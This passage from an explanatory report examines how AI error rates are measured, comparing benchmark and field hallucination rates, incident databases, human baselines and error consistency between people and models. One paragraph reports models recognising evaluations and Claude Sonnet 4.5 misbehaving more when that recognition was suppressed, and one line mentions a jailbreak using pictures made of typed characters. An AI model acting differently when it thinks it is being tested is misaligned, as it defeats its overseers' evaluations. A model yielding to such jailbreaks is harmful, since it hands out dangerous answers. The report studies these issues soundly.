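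Other benchmarks are harder than ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 49% hallucination rate for the default GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions. In production, fewer than 10% of the main version's claims were wrong. The first rate is per question and the second is per claim, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap shows that a benchmark can overstate error in ordinary use as well as understate it.

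The production figures also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. An average answer from the reasoning version of GPT-5 contained 7.2 correct claims, so a 4.5% error rate means about one wrong claim for every three answers. Only 4.8% of answers had a major error, so most of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers.

A language model with web access did the scoring. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports that people agreed with it on 75% of the claims they checked, and that OpenAI thought the scoring model was often right when they disagreed. Even so, a modest number of false alarms could account for much of a 4.5% error rate.

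OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 was less informative. The Verge (2026) reports the company's claim that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its GPT-5.3 predecessor on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine and law. The rate of such claims could have fallen from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%.

The company also said the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. These conversations are a biased sample because users flagged them after seeing a mistake. If some of the mistakes were random, the old model would also do better on a second attempt, so a fair comparison has to use new responses from both models.

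OpenAI could publish more absolute rates. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* already estimates how often the model produces disallowed content on a sample that resembles user traffic.

Figures for hallucination can also have quite different denominators. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 a hallucination rate of 86% on one benchmark. As Zieminski explains in a newsletter, this is the share of questions the model didn't get right on which it made up an answer instead of abstaining. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about

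0.86 × 43% ≈ 37%

of all the questions.

### Incident reports without exposure

The AI Incident Database, which anyone can contribute to, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. A count like this depends on how often systems fail per use, how much people use them and how likely people are to report failures. To turn it into a rate, an analyst has to divide it by exposure, such as miles driven or questions answered. Advanced Television cites an OECD incident count that doubled but gives no measure of exposure. If use had tripled in the same period and reporting habits hadn't changed, incidents per use would have fallen by a third.

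Williams cites a database of more than 2,293 legal incidents involving AI hallucinations. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, a detector flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. That much growth in AI use could have produced many times more incidents even if AI's error rate had stayed the same.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to tracking a disease through incomplete case reports. The paper checks the incident database against official records of self-driving cars in California, which requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days and total autonomous miles every year.

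The database was a poor substitute for the official record. Its monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of reported collisions, and allowing for delays in reporting raised this to at most 0.20. The researchers also used each record separately to sort months into phases, such as rapid expansion. The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. (The paper counts 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, a period that contains 74, so the exact figures may need correction.)

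The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the volume of incidents to growing use rather than worsening safety. But the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data don't establish that the cars became safer.

Abraham and colleagues found 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles and warned against comparing this rate with rates of police-reported crashes. The two counts include different events, because most police-reported crashes never reach the news and an incident can be reported in the news without a police report.

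For many other harms, nobody records a measure of exposure as useful as miles. To study deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), the researchers estimated exposure from the number of users who had starred eight software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Stars measure programmers' interest in the software rather than how often criminals use it.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who know an industry can still use incident reports to judge whether a harm is spreading. Their example is that reports reflect the arrival of new self-driving services in California. They already knew that history, so the example is weak evidence that experts could recognise a new trend as it happens. Incident databases are more dependable for showing what can go wrong than for showing whether a harm is spreading.

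### Why test and field results differ

Test questions are often clearer than the ones users ask. ChatEurope found that its chatbot answered best when a question named a topic, place and period. With broader questions, it was more likely to rely on articles from the wrong period. An evaluator who writes only precise questions will underestimate how often this happens.

Tests built from realistic messages can come much closer to field results. *GPT-5 System Card* also covers sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary, quotes OpenAI's sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic. The main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, which is 64% lower than the 0.145 scored by a recent GPT-4o. In early measurements on real traffic, OpenAI found that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

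Developers also change products without renaming them. The default GPT-5's hallucination rate on SimpleQA was 49% for the August 2025 version and 52% for the October version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company released new versions of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August 2026 but kept the July versions in its coding product. A field record that gives only the model's name would mix errors from the July and August versions. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate when the facts change, as happened with the question about the prime minister.

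Errors that nobody notices make field results look better than they are. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people tend to follow incorrect automated advice because they overlook signs of error or trust the system more than their own judgement. Axios's *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* warns that people may stop checking altogether as systems become more accurate. If so, reported errors could fall faster than actual ones.

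A company can estimate the number of unreported errors by checking a random sample of answers that nobody complained about. Suppose a system gives 100,000 answers and users report 200 errors, a rate of 0.2%. The company checks 500 of the other answers and finds errors in 25, or 5%. That implies about 4,990 unreported errors and a total error rate of about 5.2%, roughly 26 times the reported rate.

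Some models can also recognise an evaluation. Needham and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the two apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some cases. Recognition is therefore a particular problem for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent follows its rules. It matters less for factual questions, because recognising a test doesn't help a model supply a fact it doesn't know.

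### The demand for failure rates in legal practice

Lawyers can use error rates by task to decide how thoroughly to check an AI tool's output. Under American Bar Association guidance, they must check it, but the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. They can do less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. A New York court policy that took effect in June 2026 includes a model rule that judges may adopt. The rule requires anyone who uses AI in a filing to understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to review the filing carefully.

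Williams, who works for the New York courts, examined the state's court rules, ethics opinions, bar association reports and training materials. These documents call for error rates, independent tests and lists of tasks for which lawyers should not use AI, but the evidence needed to produce them doesn't exist. Lawyers need to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Existing studies measure only how often particular tools failed at the time of testing, and their methods differ too much to compare their results.

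Part of the difficulty is that the profession has no common list of tasks or definition of an error. Many of the relevant documents are also confidential, so outside researchers can't easily test tools on them. Williams proposes shared error measures, maintained benchmarks, and testing software that legal institutions can run on their private data.

Nobody is clearly responsible for the work either. The New York courts' technology division approves AI tools as technologically safe, but not as suitable for any particular legal task. Bar associations advise lawyers to vet tools for reliability, but acknowledge that independent benchmarks aren't available. Legal aid programmes are supposed to track their own error rates, but few have enough cases to do it well. If a clinic checks 60 AI-drafted replies to eviction notices and finds errors in three, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate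 runs from 1.7% to 13.7%.

Careful review of every filing can catch an invented case whatever the tool's error rate, but it is much less effective against omissions. A brief that leaves out the most important precedent may look complete, and a reviewer can find the gap only by repeating the research.

Williams goes further, arguing that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents, because each is a particular piece of writing and a judgement about one doesn't generalise to others. This is too strong, because an error rate can show how much checking a type of brief needs, even though it can't prove that a particular brief is sound. A court system or bar association could have lawyers independently repeat the research for a random sample of tasks, grade the seriousness of any omissions, and record how many an ordinary review had caught. This would be expensive, but many firms and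 clinics could share the results.

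## Setting a human baseline

Magesh and colleagues measured how often legal research tools hallucinate. A law firm can't tell from those rates whether the tools are less reliable than its junior lawyers, because it doesn't know how many of the same questions the lawyers would get wrong. To find out, it needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks as the AI system.

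A human baseline depends heavily on who takes the test. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2020), which introduced the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, gives two human figures. Online workers without relevant training got 34.5% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper estimates expert accuracy at about 89.8%, based on the scores of top candidates in real exams. A model that scored 60% was therefore well above the untrained workers but well below the experts.

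Test conditions matter as much for people as for AI systems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. With a two-hour limit, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now old, but the reversal shows that a time limit can determine whether people or AI agents score higher.

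Access to tools can matter just as much. In another study that Margondai and colleagues discuss, a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 80–85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the study barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues. That rule is reasonable in a test of what physicians can work out alone, but the resulting 80% error rate is a poor estimate of their error rate in a clinic, where they can look things up.

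How researchers count careless mistakes can change a human baseline. Experts scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, or 74% after the researchers discounted mistakes that the experts had identified themselves. The higher score is closer to what the experts knew, but the lower one is fairer for comparison with a model whose mistakes are all counted.

### Human scores on ARC-AGI-2

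ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The test-taker studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives the average human score as 60%, but the benchmark's leaderboard lists a "human panel" at 100% because each puzzle in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two people. A model that scores 85% is therefore 25 points above the average test-taker but 15 points below the panel.

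Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. The average depends on which puzzles one includes and how one combines the results:

| What the figure covers | Human score |
|---|---|
| All 13,405 attempts, including puzzles later dropped | 62% |
| All attempts on the final puzzles | 66% |
| Final puzzles, averaged by puzzle | 75% |
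| Estimate for the semi-private set | 53% or lower |
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

The 53% comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a critique of the leaderboard. It was read from a chart in the technical paper, which shows that each puzzle in the semi-private set was solved by an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried it. The models' leaderboard scores are based on the same 120 puzzles, so the 53% is the most relevant average for comparison with the models. The higher averages seem to be dominated by easier puzzles intended for training.

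A group can score almost 100% even if each member solves only about half the puzzles. Suppose nine people each have an independent 53% chance of solving any puzzle. The probability that at least two of them solve it is

1 − 0.47⁹ − 9 × 0.53 × 0.47⁸ ≈ 98.8%

This resembles pass@k but requires two successes instead of one. To compare a model with the panel on equal terms, an evaluator would run the model nine times and count the puzzles it solved at least twice.

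The panel's 100% is also guaranteed, because Chollet and colleagues dropped every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. Some very hard puzzles still pass this filter. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it. According to the critique, some puzzles may also have more than one reasonable answer, in which case a low human score partly reflects bad luck in guessing the intended one.

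The way participants were paid may have lowered the human scores. They received $115–150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn more by skipping hard puzzles than by persisting. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so many skips counted as failures. People paid to work patiently through a fixed set would probably have done better.

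The label "human panel" changes meaning between versions of the benchmark. The 98% listed for ARC-AGI-1 was the score of one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles. The 100% listed for ARC-AGI-2 makes that version look slightly easier, although its designers made it harder. Ordinary online workers averaged 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. Yet *H-ARC* (2024) found that for 98.8% of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles, at least one of about ten online participants succeeded.

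The ARC Prize Foundation matched conditions for people and AI systems more closely in the game-based ARC-AGI-3. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, both received the same instructions, and each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen. The foundation still removed or revised games that were too hard for people. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore reflects how it selected them, and an ordinary player should expect to fail some.

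### Disputed claims of parity

Before language models, researchers claimed that AI had matched human performance in speech recognition, translation and image labelling. Later work found the human baseline behind each claim inadequate.

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong et al., 2016) compared Microsoft's speech recognition system with professional transcribers. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, the transcribers had a word error rate of 5.9% and the system had one of 5.8%. On CallHome, which contains calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.3% and 11.0%. The transcribers followed an ordinary commercial process in which one person transcribed a call and another corrected the result.

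Saon and colleagues at IBM measured human error rates again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). They used three transcribers and an additional quality check, and the best error rates were 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. More careful work had cut human errors on CallHome by about two-fifths, so most of the case for parity there was gone. Microsoft's comparison was still relevant to a company that buys ordinary transcription, but it didn't show that the system could match people at their best.

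In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system matched human quality in translating Chinese news into English, after bilingual crowd workers rated individual sentences. Two papers that year disputed the choice of judges and texts. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare the same system's output with human translations. The professionals preferred the human versions when they read whole documents, where they could notice inconsistent names or a pronoun that referred to the wrong person. When they judged the accuracy of isolated sentences, they had no significant preference. Toral and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, pointed out that half the test material had been translated into Chinese from English, and such text tends to be simpler. On material first written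 in Chinese, the human translations were better.

The best-known baseline for image labelling came from one person. Andrej Karpathy practised on 500 images from the ImageNet collection and then labelled 1,500 more, choosing up to five labels for each from a list of 1,000. The correct label was missing from his choices 5.1% of the time. A second person, who had practised on only 100 images, had an error rate of 12.0%. When *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, the press announced that a machine had beaten people. But even with Karpathy as the standard, the 95% interval for his error rate runs from about 4% to 6%, so the difference was far too small to show that the machine was better. Many of the labels were also dog breeds, which test specialised knowledge more than eyesight. The paper cautioned that its result didn't mean machines were better at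 recognising objects in general.

These objections show that a claim about a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point needs a human baseline measured at least that precisely. The systems were not necessarily bad, and later ones improved a good deal.

### Errors and disagreement in the answer key

A faulty answer key distorts the comparison even when people and AI systems take an identical test. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of MMLU questions have errors in the key. Suppose that on such a test the experts truly err on 5% of questions and an AI system on 2%, and that neither ever happens to give the faulty answer. Their measured error rates are

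experts: 0.935 × 5% + 6.5% ≈ 11.2%

AI system: 0.935 × 2% + 6.5% ≈ 8.4%

The AI system makes 60% fewer mistakes but appears to make only 25% fewer. A perfect test-taker would score 93.5% because the answer key contains mistakes. A model could score higher by reproducing those mistakes, perhaps because it had seen them in training, and so appear to outperform any expert who answered correctly.

The problem is worse when a question has no single right answer. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as moral judgement, irony and social situations. They collected 2,685 responses from 117 people, who matched the benchmarks' labels 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions but 45% on whether a remark was supportive, below the 50% a coin toss would give.

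One of those remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The benchmark labels it unsupportive, but people gave it an average rating of 69.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant definitely supportive. The benchmark would mark an AI system wrong for agreeing with most of them. A system that scored 100% would be closer to the people who wrote the labels than to the public.

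Ying and colleagues chose benchmarks with subjective questions, so the 30% disagreement doesn't carry over to mathematics. Participants also answered with sliders, and converting their ratings to the benchmarks' fixed choices may have caused some of the disagreement. But many participants were confident in their intermediate ratings, which suggests that they weren't simply unsure of the right answer.

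For such questions, the researchers recommend comparing an AI system's answers with the full distribution of human answers. An evaluator should also find out why people disagree. The disagreement is worth keeping in the benchmark if the remark itself is ambiguous, but if people have read a badly worded question in two ways, the evaluator should rewrite the question.

### A scale based on the world's population

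A score of 60% on one test and 80% on another can't be compared directly if different people set the two baselines. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the whole world's population as a common reference. An item's level is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of people in the world who would get it right and B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, an item that everyone can do has level 0, one that 10% can do has level 1, and one that 1% can do has level 2. Each further level makes success ten times as rare. Romero and colleagues use this to calibrate the 18 demand scales of ADeLe, whose levels come from written rubrics.

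Nobody has given these items to a sample of the whole world, so the researchers started from five narrower sources:

| Source | People tested | Items used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR, a public reasoning test | About 240,000 people, with an average age of about 25 | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, mostly aged 40–69 | 13 |
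| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

A language model then estimates what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. In one example, 19% of PISA students correctly calculated a man's walking speed from the length of his stride. The model receives the question, that percentage and a description of the students, and must consider age, schooling, forgetting and health. If it estimates that 8% of people worldwide would succeed, the question's level is −log₁₀(0.08), or about 1.1.

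Romero and colleagues tested this method by giving models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asking them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the same test. On ICAR, the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points from assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, the models' errors averaged 12 to 16 points. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates, so the unadjusted rates were better for ranking the TIMSS questions by difficulty.

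Extrapolating to the whole world is a much larger step than extrapolating from a subgroup to its own test population, and there are no worldwide results to check it against. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that their errors grew with cultural distance and that language models have Western biases. Estimation errors also matter more on harder items. If the true rate is 15%, an estimate that is 12 points off could be 3% or 27%, which correspond to levels of about 1.5 and 0.6.

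The calibration showed that a level doesn't mean the same thing on every scale. Each extra level made success about 32 times as rare for volume (the amount of work in a task) and about five times as rare for knowledge. For comprehension, success rates hardly changed with the level. On the scale for understanding other minds, success was slightly more common at higher levels, probably because the scale had few difficult items. Converting an AI system's level into the share of people who reach it is therefore premature on several scales, though the results are useful for revising the rubrics.

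*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes testing the reference group directly to avoid extrapolation. The group would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. People and AI systems would get the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools. For each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, the evaluator would report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

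This reference group is easier to interpret than the whole world's population, which includes babies and people with dementia. But the framework is a proposal, and several of the faculties don't yet have good tests. A percentile also doesn't show how often a system is wrong. A system could outperform 99% of people on a hard test and still get half the questions wrong, which an employer would need to know before using it unsupervised.

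### Reporting the baseline

Readers can judge a baseline only if its designers describe it. Romero and colleagues cite a review that found small or convenient samples, different test items for people and models, and missing measures of uncertainty. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should report when they test a model for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. For a human baseline, the main items are:

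- the number of people, their qualifications and how the evaluator recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's
- the time allowed and the time people typically spent
- the resources they could use, such as the internet
- the payment or other incentive to do well

A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by honestly describing a weak baseline.

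In one of the standard's invented examples, fifteen specialists have eight hours, earn $200 an hour plus bonuses, and average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would look better than the experts, but the data couldn't establish that it was, because 70% falls within that interval. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that three developers' reports from spring 2025 differed noticeably from the standard.

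### Blind comparison with professionals' work

Exam questions leave out much of what professionals do. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) instead requires finished work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals in the same occupation compare an AI system's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

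Margondai and colleagues report that graders rated the best model of 2025 as good as or better than the expert on just under half of the tasks. OpenAI later announced rates of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. OpenAI designed the benchmark and reported the results for its own models, so independent replication would be valuable.

Because these rates count ties as well as wins, parity is above 50%. If two equally good workers tie on 10% of tasks and split the rest evenly, each wins or ties 55% of the time. The 2025 result was therefore somewhat further from parity than it sounds, while the 2026 result is well above it. The graders are also an uncertain standard, since two of them agreed on only about 71% of comparisons.

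A loss in GDPval doesn't mean that the work contained an error, only that the grader preferred the expert's. OpenAI therefore asked professionals to rate how bad GPT-5's losing work was. They considered most of it usable, but rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. The last category covers work that could do serious harm, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic failures made up roughly

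0.61 × 3% ≈ 1.8%

of all tasks. To tell whether that is worse than human performance, graders would have to rate the experts' losing work in the same way. A newer model could also win far more often without having fewer catastrophic failures, because the win rate doesn't measure severity.

GDPval gives the model a complete brief and the necessary files and scores one finished product. At work, a professional often has to find out what the client wants, and somebody has to check the result. Margondai and colleagues note that the widely repeated claim that models do these tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply leaves out the cost of specifying, checking and integrating the work.

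### How often people err at routine work

People make mistakes even at simple tasks they do every day. In 2003 Flynn, Barker and Carnahan published an observational study of 50 American pharmacies. Observers found 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions, an error rate of 1.7%. They considered five of the errors clinically important, or about one in every 900 prescriptions.

Checking doesn't always reduce human error much. In *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011), 195 students each entered data from 30 sheets. Some compared their entries with the sheets by eye, and others entered everything twice and resolved the mismatches. Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and wasn't significantly better than no checking.

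Safety engineers have studied human error for decades in a field called human reliability assessment. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies attribute 50% to 90% of accidents to human failure, depending on the industry. These percentages don't measure how often people err, because operators could cause most of a plant's accidents and still err very rarely if its equipment fails even less often.

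One of the field's main methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, does give rates for individual actions. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants includes these:

| Action | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Skipping an item on a short checklist, ticking items off | 0.1% |
| Skipping an item on a long checklist, ticking items off | 0.3% |
| Skipping an item on a long checklist, not ticking items off | 1% |
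| Skipping a step when ignoring the written procedure | 5% |
| Missing a colleague's error in a routine check with written materials | 10% |

The handbook adjusts these rates for the circumstances. Moderately high stress, for instance, doubles a skilled worker's error rate on a routine task and quadruples a novice's. Many of the figures rest partly on expert judgement, and Xiao and colleagues still list scarce data as a weakness of the field. The figures are rough estimates, but they show that people have error profiles too. For example, the rate for skipping a step varies by a factor of 50 with the length of the list and how the worker uses it.

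Small error rates add up over a long job. A worker who ticks off a checklist and skips 0.3% of steps has a 26% chance of skipping at least one step in a 100-step procedure. If a colleague checks each step and catches 90% of the omissions, the chance that at least one remains falls to about 3%. An AI system that skips 1% of steps would be less reliable than this worker alone and far less reliable than the two colleagues together, but more reliable than a worker who ignores the procedure.

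## Whether AI systems and people make the same mistakes

People have designed many checks around their own mistakes. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that casinos rotate their dealers because anyone who does one task for too long makes mistakes, and that surgical teams count their instruments in case they have left one inside a patient. They argue that AI needs new kinds of checks because its mistakes are different. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often say "I don't know". Schneier and Sanders say that a language model's mistakes don't cluster around particular topics, so its output might be as likely to include the claim that cabbages eat goats as a mistake in calculus. They add that its wrong answers will be just as confident as its right ones.

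The claim about clustering is too strong. OpenAI's coding agents were much better at some kinds of research task than others, and AI systems in METR's data usually either passed a given task every time or failed it every time. Such errors may look random to a person who doesn't know what makes a task hard for the system. The claim about confidence has better support. The wrong answers in Akimitsu's economics experiment looked much like right ones, and Rabanser and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence was often a poor guide to which tasks it had failed.

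Schneier and Sanders also list some similarities. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it changes people's answers to opinion polls. Some models, perhaps like people, remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Other failures have no human counterpart. For example, a model answered dangerous questions because someone had posed them in pictures made of typed characters. To measure how far human and AI errors overlap, researchers have to give people and models the same items and compare their results item by item.

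### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. Two decision-makers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Some agreement is inevitable, because two very accurate decision-makers will both be right most of the time. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and they make errors independently, then

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

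Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that was possible. Statisticians call the formula Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the two fail on the same items no more often than chance, and a kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. A negative kappa means they tend to fail on different items.

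Suppose a person and a model are each 90% accurate. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If they actually agree on 88% of items, then

κ = (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

The model and the person are each 90% accurate, and they disagree on 12% of items. Since they are equally accurate, each is wrong alone on 6%, so both are wrong on another 4%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1%. A manager who assumes independence will expect the person to catch 90% of the model's errors, but the person will catch only 60%.

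When both have the same error rate e, the share of the model's errors that the person also makes is

e + κ(1 − e)

With a kappa of one third, the person is also wrong on 40% of the model's errors when both have an error rate of 10%, and on 34% when both have an error rate of 1%. If their errors were independent, the second figure would be 1%, so assuming independence becomes more misleading as the person and the model improve. These figures apply to a person who works out every answer without seeing the model's. Someone who reads the model's answer first may do worse, since people often accept wrong answers they are shown.

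Kappa is hard to estimate precisely when errors are rare. In a test of 100 items, the person and model above would share four errors. Kappa would be 0.11 if they happened to share two instead, and 0.56 if they shared six.

### Object recognition

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image recognition. Ten people had looked at each image for a fifth of a second and chosen one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. The images were hard to recognise because they were line drawings, silhouettes, or pictures in which one object had the texture of another. The researchers gave the same images to 16 convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind of network for vision.

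In two of the three experiments, the kappa between networks and people was close to zero. In all three, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another, even though the networks made more errors. A person would therefore have been a much better check on one of these networks than a second network would.

Later models have become far more accurate. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models on photographs with six artificial distortions, such as a mosaic of other pictures or a layer of stickers. They chose distortions unlikely to occur even in the huge collections of web images that developers now use for training. The best model averaged 67.5% accuracy across the distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best of 19 people. Some models could still classify images when the stickers hid nearly the whole object, probably by using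 the little background left visible.

A caption in the paper gives the kappa between these models and people as 0.15 to 0.45, though the main text gives it as 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that models still work quite differently from people. But only one person saw each image, so the study can't show how consistent people are with each other, which makes it hard to tell whether 0.45 is low.

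*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) provides such a figure for silhouettes, based on 80 of the images from the earlier experiments and the ten people's answers. The average kappa between two people was 0.489, and individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. People therefore differ a good deal in which silhouettes they find hard. A model with a kappa of 0.45 would be nearly as consistent with people as they are with each other, at least on these images.

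Of the 45 models in the study, 34 were more accurate than the people, who averaged 72%. Only four of the 34 also reached a kappa of 0.489, the level for two typical people. All four were commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 had a median kappa of about 0.38, which is well above zero but only 78% of the human figure.

Accuracy was a poor guide to which models made mistakes like people's. When Athreya and Malladi compared models in pairs, the more accurate model made the less human-like errors in 37% of pairs. The results for individual models are uncertain because an accurate model makes few errors on 80 images. The images and answers have also been public since 2019, so some models may have seen them in training.

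### Everyday reasoning and language

Similarities between human and AI errors are easier to find in language. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with a missing word. In one, soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the soup gets either "warmer" or "colder". The intended answer is "colder", since the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models tended to get it wrong. Both did well when the soup was on the stove.

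People averaged 71%, and Gemma 4 12B, which matched them best of many models, averaged 61%. When the questions were divided into 22 groups by subject and format, Gemma mostly scored low on the same groups as people did, with a correlation of 0.89. The other models matched people less closely, and averaging over groups hides differences on individual questions. In a further set of scenarios that differed only in an irrelevant detail, the correlation across individual items was 0.40.

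The irrelevant details had large effects on people. When the scenario mentioned coffee on the table, 79% of participants correctly said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it mentioned stew. Some of these answers may not be mistakes in the ordinary sense, because someone who hears about a stew and a stove may reasonably assume that somebody is heating the stew, even if the sentence says it is on the table.

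People who answered a question wrongly were much more likely to get it wrong again when it reappeared later, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. Some justified their wrong answers. This counts against the contrast Schneier and Sanders draw, because people, too, can be wrong without showing any sign of ignorance.

To look for a cause of the human-like errors, Studdiford and Lupyan switched off small parts of the models. Switching off the parts that responded most to particular content, such as "painting" or "mountain", made the answers much less like people's, while switching off those that responded to abstract relations, such as "north of", had less effect. The errors therefore seem to come from associations with particular content, although the experiment can't show that people make them for the same reason.

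The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, largely because they avoided common human mistakes.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) found a similar pattern in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, which tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. Four were garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader into a wrong interpretation. For example, many readers of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" think the man hunted the deer.

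| Kind of sentence | People | GPT-5, low reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Garden-path | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Other difficult structures | 32.4% | 93.7% |

The other structures mostly strain memory, for example by nesting one clause inside another. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that models handle these structures better because models have more working memory, whereas a garden-path sentence requires the reader to discard an interpretation.

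The seven structures' order of difficulty tended to be closer to the human order for larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for o4-mini. But this similarity could disappear when a model used more computation. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5's accuracy on garden-path sentences rose to about 88%, far above the human level. People also had a harder task, because they saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and couldn't reread the sentence.

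### Which wrong answer, and how serious

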